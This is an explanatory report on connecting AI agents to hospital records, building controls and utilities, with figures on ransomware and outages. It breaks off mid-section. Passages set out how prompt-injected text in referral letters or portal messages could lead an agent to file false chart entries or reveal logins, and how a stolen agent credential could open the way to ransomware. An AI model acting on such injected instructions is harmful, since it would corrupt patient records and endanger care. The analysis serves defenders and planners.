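# Should AI agents be kept off the control systems of hospitals and critical infrastructure?

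## What are operational control systems, and where does AI connect to them?

Operational technology (OT) means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the computers that open valves, start pumps and hold a room at a given temperature. Power stations, waterworks, factories and almost all large modern buildings use it. Information technology (IT) means the systems that store and process information, such as email, billing and records. The two were long separate because control systems used specialised hardware and their own communication protocols and had no link to the office network. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how owners lost much of this isolation when they adopted ordinary computers and network standards to see plant data from the office and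 reach equipment remotely.

AI now reaches control systems through those same connections. Engineers have used machine learning in critical infrastructure for many years, as nine security agencies from seven countries note in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Language models and AI agents, meaning software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, are newer. People disagree about whether operators should let such agents anywhere near a control system, and much of the disagreement depends on details that the word "AI" doesn't specify: what kind of model it is, which system it connects to, and whether it can change anything there.

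### One hospital

In a hospital, the electronic health record (EHR) is the software that holds patient charts and carries orders, results and medication lists. Bedside devices include infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs in controlled amounts, and monitors. A building management system controls ventilation, heating, cooling, power and access.

*Building cybersecurity into health care facilities*, by Tim Koch and colleagues in HFM Magazine, lists emergency generators, chilled water, boilers, medical gas, fire alarms, refrigerator temperature monitors, nurse call, lifts and pneumatic tubes among a hospital's operational technology (OT). Builders used to keep these systems separate but now link them so they can share data. Scott Gee, a cybersecurity adviser at the American Hospital Association (AHA), said in a 2025 AHA notice that many hospitals have "vast quantities" of OT devices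 on their networks.

NIST defines operational technology (OT) as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment, or manage devices that do, and that detect or cause a direct change there. Building controls meet this definition, and NIST lists building automation as an example. When a building management system sends a command, a damper moves and the air in the room changes. The electronic health record (EHR) falls outside the definition because an order entered there changes a record, and a nurse or pharmacist who reads that record usually makes the change in the patient's care.

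Medical devices are hard to classify. *Protecting Healthcare Operational Technology and Internet of Medical Things Against Cyber Threats* (2024), from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), treats connected medical devices as a category of OT. That seems right for an infusion pump, whose software controls the flow of fluid into a vein. But these devices also exchange data with the hospital's IT systems, so the distinction between systems that keep records and systems that control equipment is less clear for them.

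A surgical team cannot work for long without ventilation, power and medical gas, and it cannot safely give drugs if nobody can open the chart, so this section does not rank the systems by importance. For building systems, the AHA (2026) advises hospitals to work out in advance how losing them would affect patient care. It also strongly recommends that life-critical OT have a manual override and be able to run while disconnected from the network. A well-known threat to the EHR is ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files or systems so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. It can stop a hospital's work without affecting any building equipment.

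OT systems tolerate change less well than IT systems. In NIST's comparison, IT staff can often fix a fault by rebooting, while OT engineers may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. IT components last about three to five years and OT components about ten to fifteen, sometimes longer. The first concern in OT is human safety, whereas in IT it is the confidentiality and integrity of data. Current AI products are hard to reconcile with OT practice because a vendor may replace the model behind a service several times in one year, while a control engineer expects to test every software change before it goes near a running plant.

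### How a control loop works

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. On a hospital ward it runs roughly as follows.

1. A sensor measures the air temperature and sends the reading to a controller. This is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves or motors in a repeating cycle.
2. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value that it tries to hold. Suppose that the setpoint is 21 °C and the reading is 23 °C.
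3. The controller's program calculates a correction from the two-degree error. A common method, proportional-integral-derivative control, adds up three terms: the error now, the error accumulated so far, and the speed at which the error is changing.
4. The controller sends the resulting command to an actuator, the part that moves something. Here it is a damper that lets in more cool air.
5. The air cools, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle begins again.

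According to NIST, control loops can have cycle times anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. No person takes part in an ordinary cycle. Operators watch the process on a screen called a human-machine interface, where they can also adjust setpoints and other parameters. Loops can also nest, so the output of one becomes the setpoint of another.

Utilities use the same arrangement over long distances. A water company may have pumping stations scattered across a county, each with its own PLC, and a control centre that runs SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software operators use to monitor and control a plant. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, for instance every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends out new setpoints as needed. Our hospital also depends on such systems for its mains water and electricity.

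Anyone who can change a setpoint, including an AI agent, can overheat a ward without altering the controller's program, because the controller will work as its engineers intended but aim for the wrong temperature.

For that reason, hazardous processes often have a separate safety system that forces equipment into a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the main controls are doing. It has its own sensors, logic and means of acting, such as a valve that shuts off fuel. According to NIST, engineers traditionally kept these systems physically apart from everything else, though some modern products let the safety system and the main controls exchange data. The most rigorous type, the safety instrumented system, is used mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A hospital has fire protection, which is similar, but the ventilation on an ordinary ward may well have no independent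 safety system that rigorous.

### The Purdue model and where AI sits on it

Engineers usually describe the path from a valve to the office network with the Purdue model, a scheme of numbered levels. It originated at Purdue University in the early 1990s. According to SANS, a security training organisation, its purpose was to define good practice for how control systems and business networks relate. CISA and its partner agencies sorted examples of AI by these levels. The table gives their examples, with the hospital added as an illustration.

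| Level | Typical contents | In the hospital | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometers, dampers, gas valves | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Controller of one air-handling unit | Small pre-trained predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
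| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operator screens | Operator's screen for the ventilation plant | Mainly predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, site operations software | Store of readings from the whole building | Predictive maintenance; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | IT systems for the site and the enterprise | EHR, billing, email | AI agents and language models for business processes; analysis of OT and IT data for anomalies and threats |

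The agencies merge the top two levels, but Packt's *The Purdue model for industrial control systems* separates them into Level 4, for site business and logistics, and Level 5, for the enterprise network. It also places a buffer zone between Levels 3 and 4. This buffer, often called a demilitarised zone, is the usual border between OT and IT.

Predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the control network. This mapping helps show where AI fits, but it is weak evidence of what operators do, because the agencies mixed established uses with potential ones and did not count installations. The agencies also expect vendors to sell more "intelligent devices" with AI features for engineering and for modifying control, which would bring newer AI to lower levels. NIST's 2023 guide predates much of this. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call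 for Comments* (2026) began a revision and proposed adding guidance on building automation and AI.

The level at which a model runs is a poor guide to what it can reach. An agent on an office server at Level 4 can affect a damper at Level 0 if it has a login to the building management system and a network path to it. Operators who want to limit AI therefore have to consider its logins and network access as well as where it runs.

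Operators have a few standard ways to cut or narrow the path to a control system. An air gap physically separates a network from all others. Segmentation divides a connected network into zones and allows only listed traffic between them. Under the firewall rules that NIST suggests, for example, a Level 4 device could not communicate directly with anything at Level 2 or below. A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, so plant readings can flow out to an analyst but no command can come back through the same device.

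### Predictive models, language-model assistants and agents

A predictive machine-learning model learns from past data to estimate a number or assign a category. In the agencies' fictional example, a system studies an industrial generator's sensor readings and maintenance records and tries to detect a failure 30 days ahead. Its output might be a probability or a date. Such a model can be wrong, and it can get worse over time as the plant changes and new readings stop resembling the old ones, which engineers call drift. But its inputs are measurements, so a stranger can't redirect it with written instructions.

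A language-model assistant takes in text and produces text. A building engineer might ask one to summarise a month of alarm logs, or a doctor might have it condense a long chart. Developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can get different answers. The models also sometimes produce plausible but false statements. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments."

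Unlike purely numerical models, language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text placed in the material it reads as an instruction. A referral letter or a maintenance ticket could carry such text. The model is vulnerable because it receives both its user's request and the document as text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

If an injection succeeds against an assistant that can only answer, the damage is limited to a bad answer, at least until someone relies on it. An AI agent can do more damage because it acts. The surrounding software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as "search the maintenance records" or "send an email". The model produces text that names a tool and the details of the call. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step, and this repeats until the task is done.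 The model can change a setpoint if the list includes a tool for doing so.

An agent resembles a control loop in that both take in information, act, and check the result. But engineers write and test the program of a programmable logic controller (PLC) before it runs, and the same inputs in the same state produce the same command. An agent decides its own steps as it works, and nobody can list all of them beforehand.

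Official definitions are looser than this three-way split. The agencies' definition of an agent includes systems that combine several machine-learning techniques without a language model. They also count conventional PLC logic and some safety systems as a form of AI that does not rely on machine learning. Taken literally, a rule to keep "AI" off control systems would therefore ban equipment that has run plants for decades, which hardly anyone proposes. The serious argument is about learned models, especially agents built on language models.

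### Reading, proposing and writing

AI systems also differ in what they may do once connected. CISA and its partners distinguish "passive" systems, whose recommendations people review, from "active" ones that directly influence control. It helps to split the passive group in two, which gives three degrees of access.

At the lowest level, the AI can only read data, and its output goes to a dashboard or report. In the agencies' example, a maintenance model has read-only access to plant data, and a separate statistical check flags predictions that look abnormal. An AI whose access is truly read-only cannot send commands, but its access still carries risks. Collected plant data can help an attacker plan a precise attack, and medical charts contain private patient information.

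At the next level, the AI suggests an action and a person carries it out. For example, the AI suggests lowering the hospital's chilled-water temperature by one degree, and an engineer reviews the suggestion and enters the new setpoint under her own login. In the EHR, the AI drafts an order, which a doctor reads and then places herself. This arrangement depends on the person really checking the suggestion, which is harder on a busy night shift.

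At the highest degree of connection, the AI has write access, which is permission to change data or send commands. A new setpoint or order takes effect through the AI's own account. The agencies urge caution here because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Many products blur the last two. They give an agent an account that can write but require a person to approve its actions before they take effect, an arrangement called a human in the loop. This is a real safeguard, but the agent still has write access. Unlike an agent without write permission, it can send a command with nothing to stop it if the approval step fails or someone switches it off to save time.

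The degree of access also does not depend on the kind of AI. A small predictive model inside a PLC may have write access so that it can balance electrical loads by itself, while a sophisticated agent may have permission only to search old maintenance records. Write access can also be partial. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs. An agent that schedules filter changes needs to write to the maintenance calendar, but it does not need an account that can alter the airflow in an operating theatre.

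## How could AI connected to health records cause an outage or a ransomware attack?

Hospitals have quickly adopted AI within their electronic health records. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* reports that more than 85 percent of the customers of Epic, the leading American vendor of health records software, now use its AI in some capacity. That figure includes many different uses, many of them fairly low-risk, so it helps to know first which tools write to the record.

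### What the tools read and what they write

Epic sells its main AI tools under three names: Art for clinicians, Penny for billing and operations, and Emmie for patients. In February 2026 it released AI Charting, which listens during a visit and drafts the clinician's note and suggested orders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *9 Epic updates in 30 days*. Penny helps with prior authorisation, the approval that American insurers require before they pay for some treatments. Emmie uses the patient's own record to answer their questions in MyChart, Epic's patient portal. Other vendors are also building AI into their electronic health records (EHRs). Oracle announced a new EHR for outpatient clinics in August 2025, which STAT (2025) described as largely powered by voice interaction and AI agents.

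| Function | What the AI reads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Searching or summarising a chart | The chart | Nothing |
| Drafting notes and discharge summaries | The conversation, the chart | A draft, which enters the record when a clinician signs it |
| Suggesting orders | The conversation, the chart | An order in a queue, which normally waits for a clinician |
| Prior authorisation | The chart, the insurer's rules | A form that goes to the insurer |
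| Following up X-ray findings | The radiologist's report | An entry in the record and an appointment |
| Answering patients | The patient's message and record | A reply to the patient |

The X-ray tool goes furthest. Jackie Gerhart, Epic's chief medical officer, told TechTarget that when a chest X-ray report recommends follow-up of an unexpected finding, the AI can add the finding to the patient's record and schedule the appointment. This requires write access, but it could plausibly help patients, because a forgotten shadow on a lung can turn out to be cancer. Epic credits Art with an early detection rate for lung cancer of 69 percent at one Cincinnati hospital, against a national average of 46 percent. The vendor's comparison can't separate the software's effect from everything else that hospital does, but it suggests what a hospital might give up by refusing such tools.

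Epic wants future versions of Penny to complete billing codes and appeals to insurers independently, and its Agent Factory lets hospitals build their own agents. Hospitals don't have to turn on all of these features. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding off on 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*).

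### Instructions hidden in a letter or a message

A hospital receives text from strangers all day, in referral letters, portal messages and scanned records from other clinics. A prompt injection in that text can do harm only if four things go wrong.

1. An outsider gets text into a document that the AI will read.
2. The model treats that text as an instruction and not as part of the document.
3. The AI has a tool that can carry the instruction out.
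4. No filter or person stops the action before it takes effect.

Hospitals can do little about the first step, since they can't refuse referral letters. How often the second step happens depends on the model and the filters the vendor has built around it. The third and fourth depend on the product and how the hospital sets it up.

If an injected instruction leads a drafting tool to suggest the wrong drug, a doctor still sees the suggestion before it becomes an order. A tool that files findings and books visits acts on text that somebody else wrote, so a falsified report could produce a false entry without anyone checking it first. If the tool can only file and book, the worst result is a false finding and a wasted appointment. An attacker could do much more through a custom agent that can read the portal, edit charts and send messages.

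A single letter with injected text affects one patient's chart, which may endanger that patient but doesn't cause an outage. To stop the hospital, the text would have to reach an agent with authority over many records, or trick an agent into revealing a login that opens other systems. A hospital-wide failure therefore requires far more steps than a wrong entry in one chart, and the hospital can prevent it by blocking any of them.

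### A stolen agent login, then ransomware

An agent needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, to sign in to the EHR. An attacker who steals it can sign in as the agent. The attacker might trick an administrator with a fake email, break into the vendor's servers, or find the credential in a file where a programmer left it.

An AI agent's credentials can be easier to abuse than a staff member's. Many hospitals make staff confirm a login on their phones, which an agent running unattended at night can't do. An agent may also open hundreds of charts an hour as part of its job, so a thief who does the same with its credentials looks less suspicious than he would with a nurse's.

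An attacker who controls an AI agent's account in the electronic health record (EHR) still needs at least one more step to launch ransomware, a step that descriptions of this danger tend to omit. The account has permissions within the EHR, but it doesn't normally control the servers the EHR runs on, and ransomware needs that control to lock the files. The attacker must find a second weakness, or the hospital must have given the agent an account that also reaches shared drives, email or administrators' tools. With only the EHR account, the attacker can still extort the hospital by copying patients' data and threatening to publish it, but that doesn't cause an outage.

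The final stage, ransomware in a hospital, is well documented. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) counted 374 attacks on American health care organisations from 2016 to 2021. The annual number more than doubled, and the attacks exposed the personal health information of nearly 42 million patients. Ransomware's share of reported health data breaches fell from 31 percent in 2021 to 11 percent (61 of 566) in 2024, according to *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*. These figures cover only data breaches, so they don't show whether hospitals lost fewer days to locked computers.

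Attackers have managed all this without help from a hospital's AI. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?*, an early draft of a study of these attacks, name the usual ways in as deceptive emails and known flaws in widely used software. An agent's credential adds another way in to a list that is already long. How much it adds depends mainly on what the account can reach. (Criminals can also use AI agents of their own to break in, but that danger exists whether or not the hospital has any AI.)

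Two incidents from 2026 give an idea of what follows a break-in, though neither is evidence about AI. In April, an incident at Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts took many electronic services offline and forced ambulances to go elsewhere. Boston 25 News' *Brockton Hospital still dealing with aftermath of cybersecurity incident* reported that the hospital cancelled chemotherapy infusions for several days, its pharmacies couldn't take new prescription orders, and staff prepared to work on paper for two weeks. University Hospitals in Cleveland noticed unusual activity on its servers on 22 October and disconnected its systems from the internet as a precaution. More than two weeks later, patients still had only limited access to MyChart, although the hospitals were open and most appointments went ahead, according to News 5 Cleveland's *UH patients face longer phone waits as cyber incident disruption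 continues*.

Part of the disruption in Cleveland, then, came from the defensive measures. A hospital that finds an intruder using its AI agent's login may likewise have to disconnect far more than the agent if it can't quickly tell what the account has accessed or changed.

### Thousands of wrong entries

No attacker is necessary for an agent to damage records on a large scale. Suppose that a hospital group lets an agent tidy its medication lists. The vendor replaces the underlying model, the new one misreads an abbreviation, and the agent begins to enter wrong doses. If it alters 20 charts a minute and nobody notices for eight hours, it touches

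20 × 60 × 8 = 9,600 charts.

The inputs are invented, but the total is always the agent's speed multiplied by the time to detection, so a hospital can reduce it by lowering either one. An alarm after 15 minutes would cut the total to 300 charts, and a software limit of two charts a minute would cut it to 960 even over the full eight hours. A human clerk with the same misunderstanding would get through far fewer charts in a shift, and a colleague might well ask what she was doing.

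Repairing the records would take the most work. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each chart, 9,600 charts take 800 hours. Restoring the previous night's backup might be quicker, but it would also erase every correct entry that doctors and nurses made during those eight hours. The hospital could find all changes made under the agent's account and reverse only those, if the agent has its own account and the log is complete. Meanwhile, doctors wouldn't know which medication lists to trust. The hospital might reasonably close the record to new entries and switch to paper while it corrected the errors, which would be an outage even though every server still worked.

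This route requires three conditions at once: the agent can write to many charts without approval for each change, its errors are plausible enough to pass the EHR's automatic checks, and nobody is monitoring how much it changes. Tools that draft notes or queue orders don't usually meet the first condition, because clinicians have to sign what they produce. The route is supported only by an argument and some arithmetic, and it applies mostly to agents that finish tasks on their own, which vendors are now moving towards.

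### A shared interface that clogs or fails

Hospital systems constantly pass messages to each other. The laboratory sends a result to the EHR, and the EHR sends an order to the pharmacy. Much of this traffic runs through shared interfaces, which are software that receives requests and passes them on. An AI agent typically uses the same interfaces.

An AI agent may send dozens of requests to answer one question and retry at once if one fails, whereas a person opens a chart and reads for a while. Suppose an interface can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 70. If new agents add 40 more, the queue grows by ten requests every second. After ten minutes it holds 6,000 requests, and a doctor who asks for a blood result waits a minute for it. After an hour, she waits six minutes. The delay gets worse if programs give up on slow requests and send them again, because each repeat adds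 to the load. Ordinary engineering can prevent this, for example by capping each agent's requests or serving clinicians first. This kind of failure therefore requires that somebody connected the agents without such a cap and that nobody noticed the queue growing.

An outage in Boston shows how far the failure of one shared component can spread, though it does not show that AI could cause such a failure. Around noon on a Thursday in October 2026, computers went down at more than 12 hospitals of Mass General Brigham, the area's largest health system. Staff turned to paper forms, and Boston 25 News' *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026) reported that the organisation had activated its incident command team. Systems began to come back that night. WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026) quoted the hospital as saying that it had not suffered a cyberattack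 and that patient care had continued except for some elective outpatient procedures. The hospital had not yet identified the cause.

In the same report, a woman said that her husband, who had had surgery that week, couldn't move to a recovery centre because staff couldn't complete the electronic transfer documents, so he stayed in his hospital bed. When electronic records are unavailable, delayed transfers like this can cause hospital beds to fill up.

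### A vendor that many hospitals share

If hundreds of hospitals rely on one company's model, a fault at that company, such as a power failure, a bad update or a cyberattack, affects all of them at once. The consequences depend on what the AI was doing. Doctors whose note-drafting tool stops will type their own notes and finish work later. A hospital that has handed its scheduling or insurance paperwork to agents, and no longer has the staff to do it by hand, will build up a backlog within days. The EHR itself would go down only if it couldn't work without the vendor's software.

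The best real case is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to Falcon, the company's security program that runs on customers' own computers, crashed Windows machines around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to look for failed services at American hospitals, and found nearly 1,100 across 759 hospitals. Of these services, 631, or 58.5 percent, either had no clinical function or could not be categorised, which leaves roughly 450 that the researchers could characterise further. Because the method detects failed services from outside the hospitals, it measures the breadth of the outage and not what happened to patients. Mass General Brigham cancelled all its scheduled non-urgent surgery, procedures and visits on the day of the outage, according to CBS News' *Microsoft outage forces Mass General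 Brigham to cancel non-urgent surgeries, hospital visits*.

The comparison with AI vendors is imperfect. A bad update to Falcon could crash the machines it protected because the software had deep access to them. A language model that runs in a distant data centre can become unavailable, but that doesn't crash the hospital's computers. An AI agent installed on hospital workstations with broad permissions would be a closer parallel.

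AI built into the EHR adds to hospitals' existing dependence on a few vendors. Epic had nearly 44 percent of the American market for acute care records in 2025, and three companies together have nearly 75 percent of the country's EHR market, according to *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026). Rahul Gomes, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire, told Hook that a large vendor has the money to use the best security models, but that an attacker who gets into the common platform "can bring everything down".

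A run of failures in November 2026 revived worries about shared dependencies beyond hospitals. Within days, outages hit Microsoft email, flights across the country, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and an internal network of the National Security Agency. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that companies and officials blamed many of them on misconfigurations, faulty updates and technical errors, and played down the idea that AI agents had caused them. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology firm in Utah, thought a coincidence was unlikely and suspected a common vendor, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford considered a common agent behind the failures very unlikely but would not rule it out. So far, the failures support a general concern about shared software but provide very little evidence about the risks of AI inside it.

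Senator Mark Warner offered a less direct explanation. He argued that AI now finds flaws in so many systems so quickly that organisations come under pressure to patch them all at once, and that the patching strains the systems. If he is right, AI can contribute to an outage even at an organisation that hasn't connected AI to any of its systems. Epic had faced similar pressure two months earlier.

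### The Epic code audit

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the first partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Claude Mythos model to look for flaws in their own software. Health systems were already worried about the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic’s Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* summarises a May white paper by the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center and Quest Diagnostics, which described Mythos as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. In August, Epic's chief security officer, Stirling Martin, confirmed at the company's annual users' meeting that Epic was taking part in Glasswing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More tidbits from Epic UGM*.

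Epic ran Mythos on its own code, and the model found vulnerabilities the company had missed. Judy Faulkner, Epic's founder and chief executive, disclosed this at a Modern Healthcare conference in September. Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026) reports that she confirmed a pause on hundreds of projects and expected the security work to take about six more weeks. Martin said that some configurations of MyChart could let outsiders open patients' charts without leaving a trace in the software's audit logs. Hospitals and clinics use MyChart with more than 320 million patient records. Epic said that the providers hold this data and that Epic has no direct access to it.

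A day later, an Epic spokeswoman qualified the announcement, saying the development schedule had not changed since the company presented it at the August meeting. That is hard to reconcile with a sudden halt, although both accounts could be true if the August schedule already allowed for the security work. News reports also disagree about the extent of the pause. SC Media's *Epic pauses product development amid cybersecurity concerns* reports that Epic paused most of its product development, while Hook writes that it paused certain new elements.

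Neither Faulkner nor Epic claimed that anyone had attacked the company or taken data, and they presented the work as preventive. The lack of a known breach is reassuring, but less so because a flaw that leaves no trace in the logs makes past misuse harder to rule out.

Martin also didn't specify whether an intruder could have changed charts as well as read them, and the audit didn't settle it. Christopher Rowland, who covered the story for the New York Times, told Hook that a hacker could, for example, erase penicillin allergies from thousands of patients' charts, and nobody would know which charts to distrust. The result would resemble the runaway agent's 9,600 charts, except that a hospital can look up what its own agent changed.

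The later news adds little. Hook's account of 9 October repeats the main facts and reports no breach. Epic (2026) had returned to product news by 15 October, writing that a growing number of health systems were adopting Emmie. Problems with MyChart in Cleveland began a week later, but they followed the hospital's own decision to disconnect from the internet and are not evidence that anyone had used the flaws in Epic's code.

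Both sides of the argument about AI in hospitals can cite this case. An AI found dangerous flaws before any known attacker did, by examining code, which requires no write access to anyone's chart. The flaws were in conventional software, so a hospital that had banned every AI agent would still have had them. But an attacker with a comparable model could look for the same kind of flaw, and one unknown flaw could expose many MyChart installations. Fixing such flaws is also awkward because a hospital, Gomes observed, can't shut its system for an hour to install an update, as a bank might.

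### What an outage does to patients

The most direct evidence on patients comes from ransomware attacks. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026, American Economic Journal: Economic Policy) links a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65. The early draft by McGlave and colleagues covers 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

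Patients who are in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently left, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore compared two differences:

effect = (attacked hospitals: in-hospital death rate of patients present when the attack began − rate of patients whose stays had just ended) − (the same difference at hospitals not under attack).

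The second bracket removes the part of the gap that would exist on an ordinary day. The calculation also adjusts for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics of each admission. It relies on the assumption that hospitals can't foresee an attack and change which patients they admit beforehand, which seems safe.

As a result, deaths rose sharply among patients already in the hospital. Neprash and colleagues measured the rise against two comparison groups. Compared with similar hospitals in other parts of the same state, the death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points on an average of 3.74 percent, a relative increase of 34 percent. Compared with hospitals that attackers hit at least five weeks later, it rose by 1.40 points on an average of 3.64 percent, a relative increase of 38 percent. That is about 13 or 14 more deaths in hospital for every 1,000 such patients.

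The estimates are imprecise. Their standard errors imply 95 percent ranges of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points for the first and 0.5 to 2.3 for the second. Leaving out two very large attacks lowers the estimates only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, though the first is then statistically significant only at a weaker level. Deaths did not detectably rise among patients at neighbouring hospitals, even though those hospitals took in many of the patients the attacked ones couldn't treat.

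McGlave and colleagues saw no similar increase in deaths within 30 days. Perhaps some patients who would have died soon after discharge died in the hospital instead because the outage delayed their departure, as happened with the transfer in Boston. In that case, the attack caused fewer extra deaths than the in-hospital figure suggests. The extra deaths may also be real but hard to detect among the larger number of people who die within a month. The data are consistent with both explanations, so the 34 to 38 percent figure should be read only as an increase in hospital deaths among older patients who were already there.

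Ransomware attacks also reduce the amount of care hospitals provide. According to the study's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospital volume falls by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovers within three weeks. In the earlier draft, ambulance arrivals fell by 26.2 percent and outpatient imaging revenue by 44.1 percent, which is consistent with hospitals turning ambulances away and losing the use of their scanners. Severity varied widely, though. News coverage documented diverted ambulances or delayed care in 31 of the 74 attacks (about 42 percent).

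How far these numbers apply to an AI failure depends on how much of the hospital it takes down and for how long. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful attack at more than 24 days, whereas Mass General Brigham began restoring its systems the same day. An outage confined to a note-drafting tool leaves the charts, the pharmacy and the scanners working, so there is no reason to expect it to raise deaths by this much. If a stolen agent login let ransomware lock the whole record, the hospital would be in much the same position as those in the study.

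## How could AI connected to utility or building controls cause physical harm?

A wrong command to a pump or a damper takes effect at once, whereas a wrong entry in a health record usually harms nobody until a clinician acts on it. How much harm the command does depends on how fast the process moves and on what else can stop it. Attackers have been sending harmful commands to equipment for years, but as far as is publicly known, investigators have traced none of the incidents described below to an AI installed in the controls. The case for worrying about such an AI rests on reasoning about how it could fail, an experiment with household devices, and incidents in which people sent the commands that a faulty or hijacked AI might send.

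### Outdated models and faulty sensors

Suppose a hospital saves energy with a predictive model that sets each room's airflow based on how people used the building in past years. The hospital then turns two offices into isolation rooms but doesn't retrain the model, so the model keeps cutting the airflow there at night, when the offices used to be empty. CISA and its partner agencies warn that changes to a plant's processes can degrade a model in this way. The operator's screen shows every room at its setpoint, even though the setpoints for the two isolation rooms are now dangerous.

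Bad sensor data can also lead an otherwise sound model to cause harm. A pharmacy cold room, for example, should stay between 2 and 8 °C. If its sensor starts reading four degrees too warm, the air is at 1 °C when the screen shows 5 °C, and an AI that lowers the setpoint by another degree or two could freeze the vaccines.

An ordinary thermostat would also act on a faulty sensor's reading, so the AI isn't the source of this problem. But the AI can spread the error if it uses the same reading to adjust other rooms, and engineers may struggle to work out afterwards which reading led to which change. However, a model that compares many sensors might detect when one disagrees with the rest, which is among the better reasons to install such a model.

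False inputs alone can cause physical damage. Ginter, Hale and Walhof report in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) that the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea because a state was jamming GPS signals. They conclude that operators need several independent checks on any important external input.

### Bad advice and false alarms

An AI with read-only access can still cause harm if operators act on its false answers. For example, an operator at a water works might see the pressure drop one night and ask a language-model assistant why. The assistant gives the plausible but false answer that demand has risen, when a main is leaking. The operator speeds up the pumps, and the weakened pipe bursts. The log will show a command from the operator's account, so investigators may not think to check the assistant's advice.

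CISA and its partners suggest that staff learn to check an AI's output against an independent source, such as another sensor, a voltage reading, or their own eyes and ears. In this case, checking the flow meters might have revealed the leak. But checking takes time, and people tend to skip it once an assistant has been right a few hundred times in a row.

False alarms wear people down in a different way, and even a fairly accurate model can produce many when real faults are rare. Suppose a water company uses a model to monitor 500 pumps and motors, and on any given day one machine in 1,000 is developing a fault. The model catches 90 percent of real faults and raises a false alarm for 2 percent of healthy machines.

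Real alarms per day: 500 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.45

False alarms per day: 499.5 × 0.02 ≈ 10

Only about one alarm in 23 is real. An operator who receives these alarms will probably start to ignore them, and may well ignore the real one. If each alarm stops the machine automatically, the company has about ten needless stoppages a day. These numbers are invented, but a buyer can do the same calculation with the vendor's error rates and the plant's own fault history. The agencies' guidance likewise advises owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, and warns that alarm errors can cause needless downtime and distract operators into making mistakes.

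### A hijacked cloud connection

Some control devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, according to CISA and its partners. An attacker who takes over that connection can steal the data sent to the vendor or falsify the advice sent back to staff. If the vendor can also send setpoints (target values such as temperature) over the connection, the attacker can operate the equipment. The controller accepts setpoints from the vendor's account no matter who is using it, and a vendor that manages chillers for 40 hospitals could send the same bad setting to all of them.

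An attack on an Israeli food processor shows how changing settings alone can damage equipment. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that the attacker changed the refrigeration system's setpoints and safety limits, switched motorised valves to manual, and fixed them open. The cold rooms and freezers warmed up, relief valves vented the carbon dioxide refrigerant into the air, and the plant lost three compressors. The attacker also changed the login to the central controller, which locked out the engineers who had come expecting to find a mechanical failure.

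The attacker changed parameters on both of the plant's refrigeration systems without running malicious software on the controllers. Engineers corrected the older system's parameters the same night. On the newer system, the attacker had also erased the record of which wire served which sensor or compressor, and the engineers spent days tracing the wiring to rebuild the record. This account comes from Profero, a security firm, which blames an Iranian state-directed group for the attack.

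The attacker got in with remote access software disguised as a Microsoft update, so AI played no part in the connection. Many buildings already have remote connections that are just as risky. Security researchers at Team82 found 23 flaws, 21 of them severe, in a web-based system used to supervise commercial refrigeration. Cooling Post reports that a live test confirmed an intruder could physically manipulate the equipment. A cloud AI service that writes setpoints adds another such connection and a commercial reason to leave it open day and night.

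In the Israeli case, the safety limits were in the same controllers as the setpoints, and anyone who could change one could change the other. A limit protects against a faulty or hijacked AI with write access only if the AI's account can't change the limit.

### How long a person has to step in

Whether a person can correct a bad command in time depends mostly on the process. For a tank, the calculation is simple:

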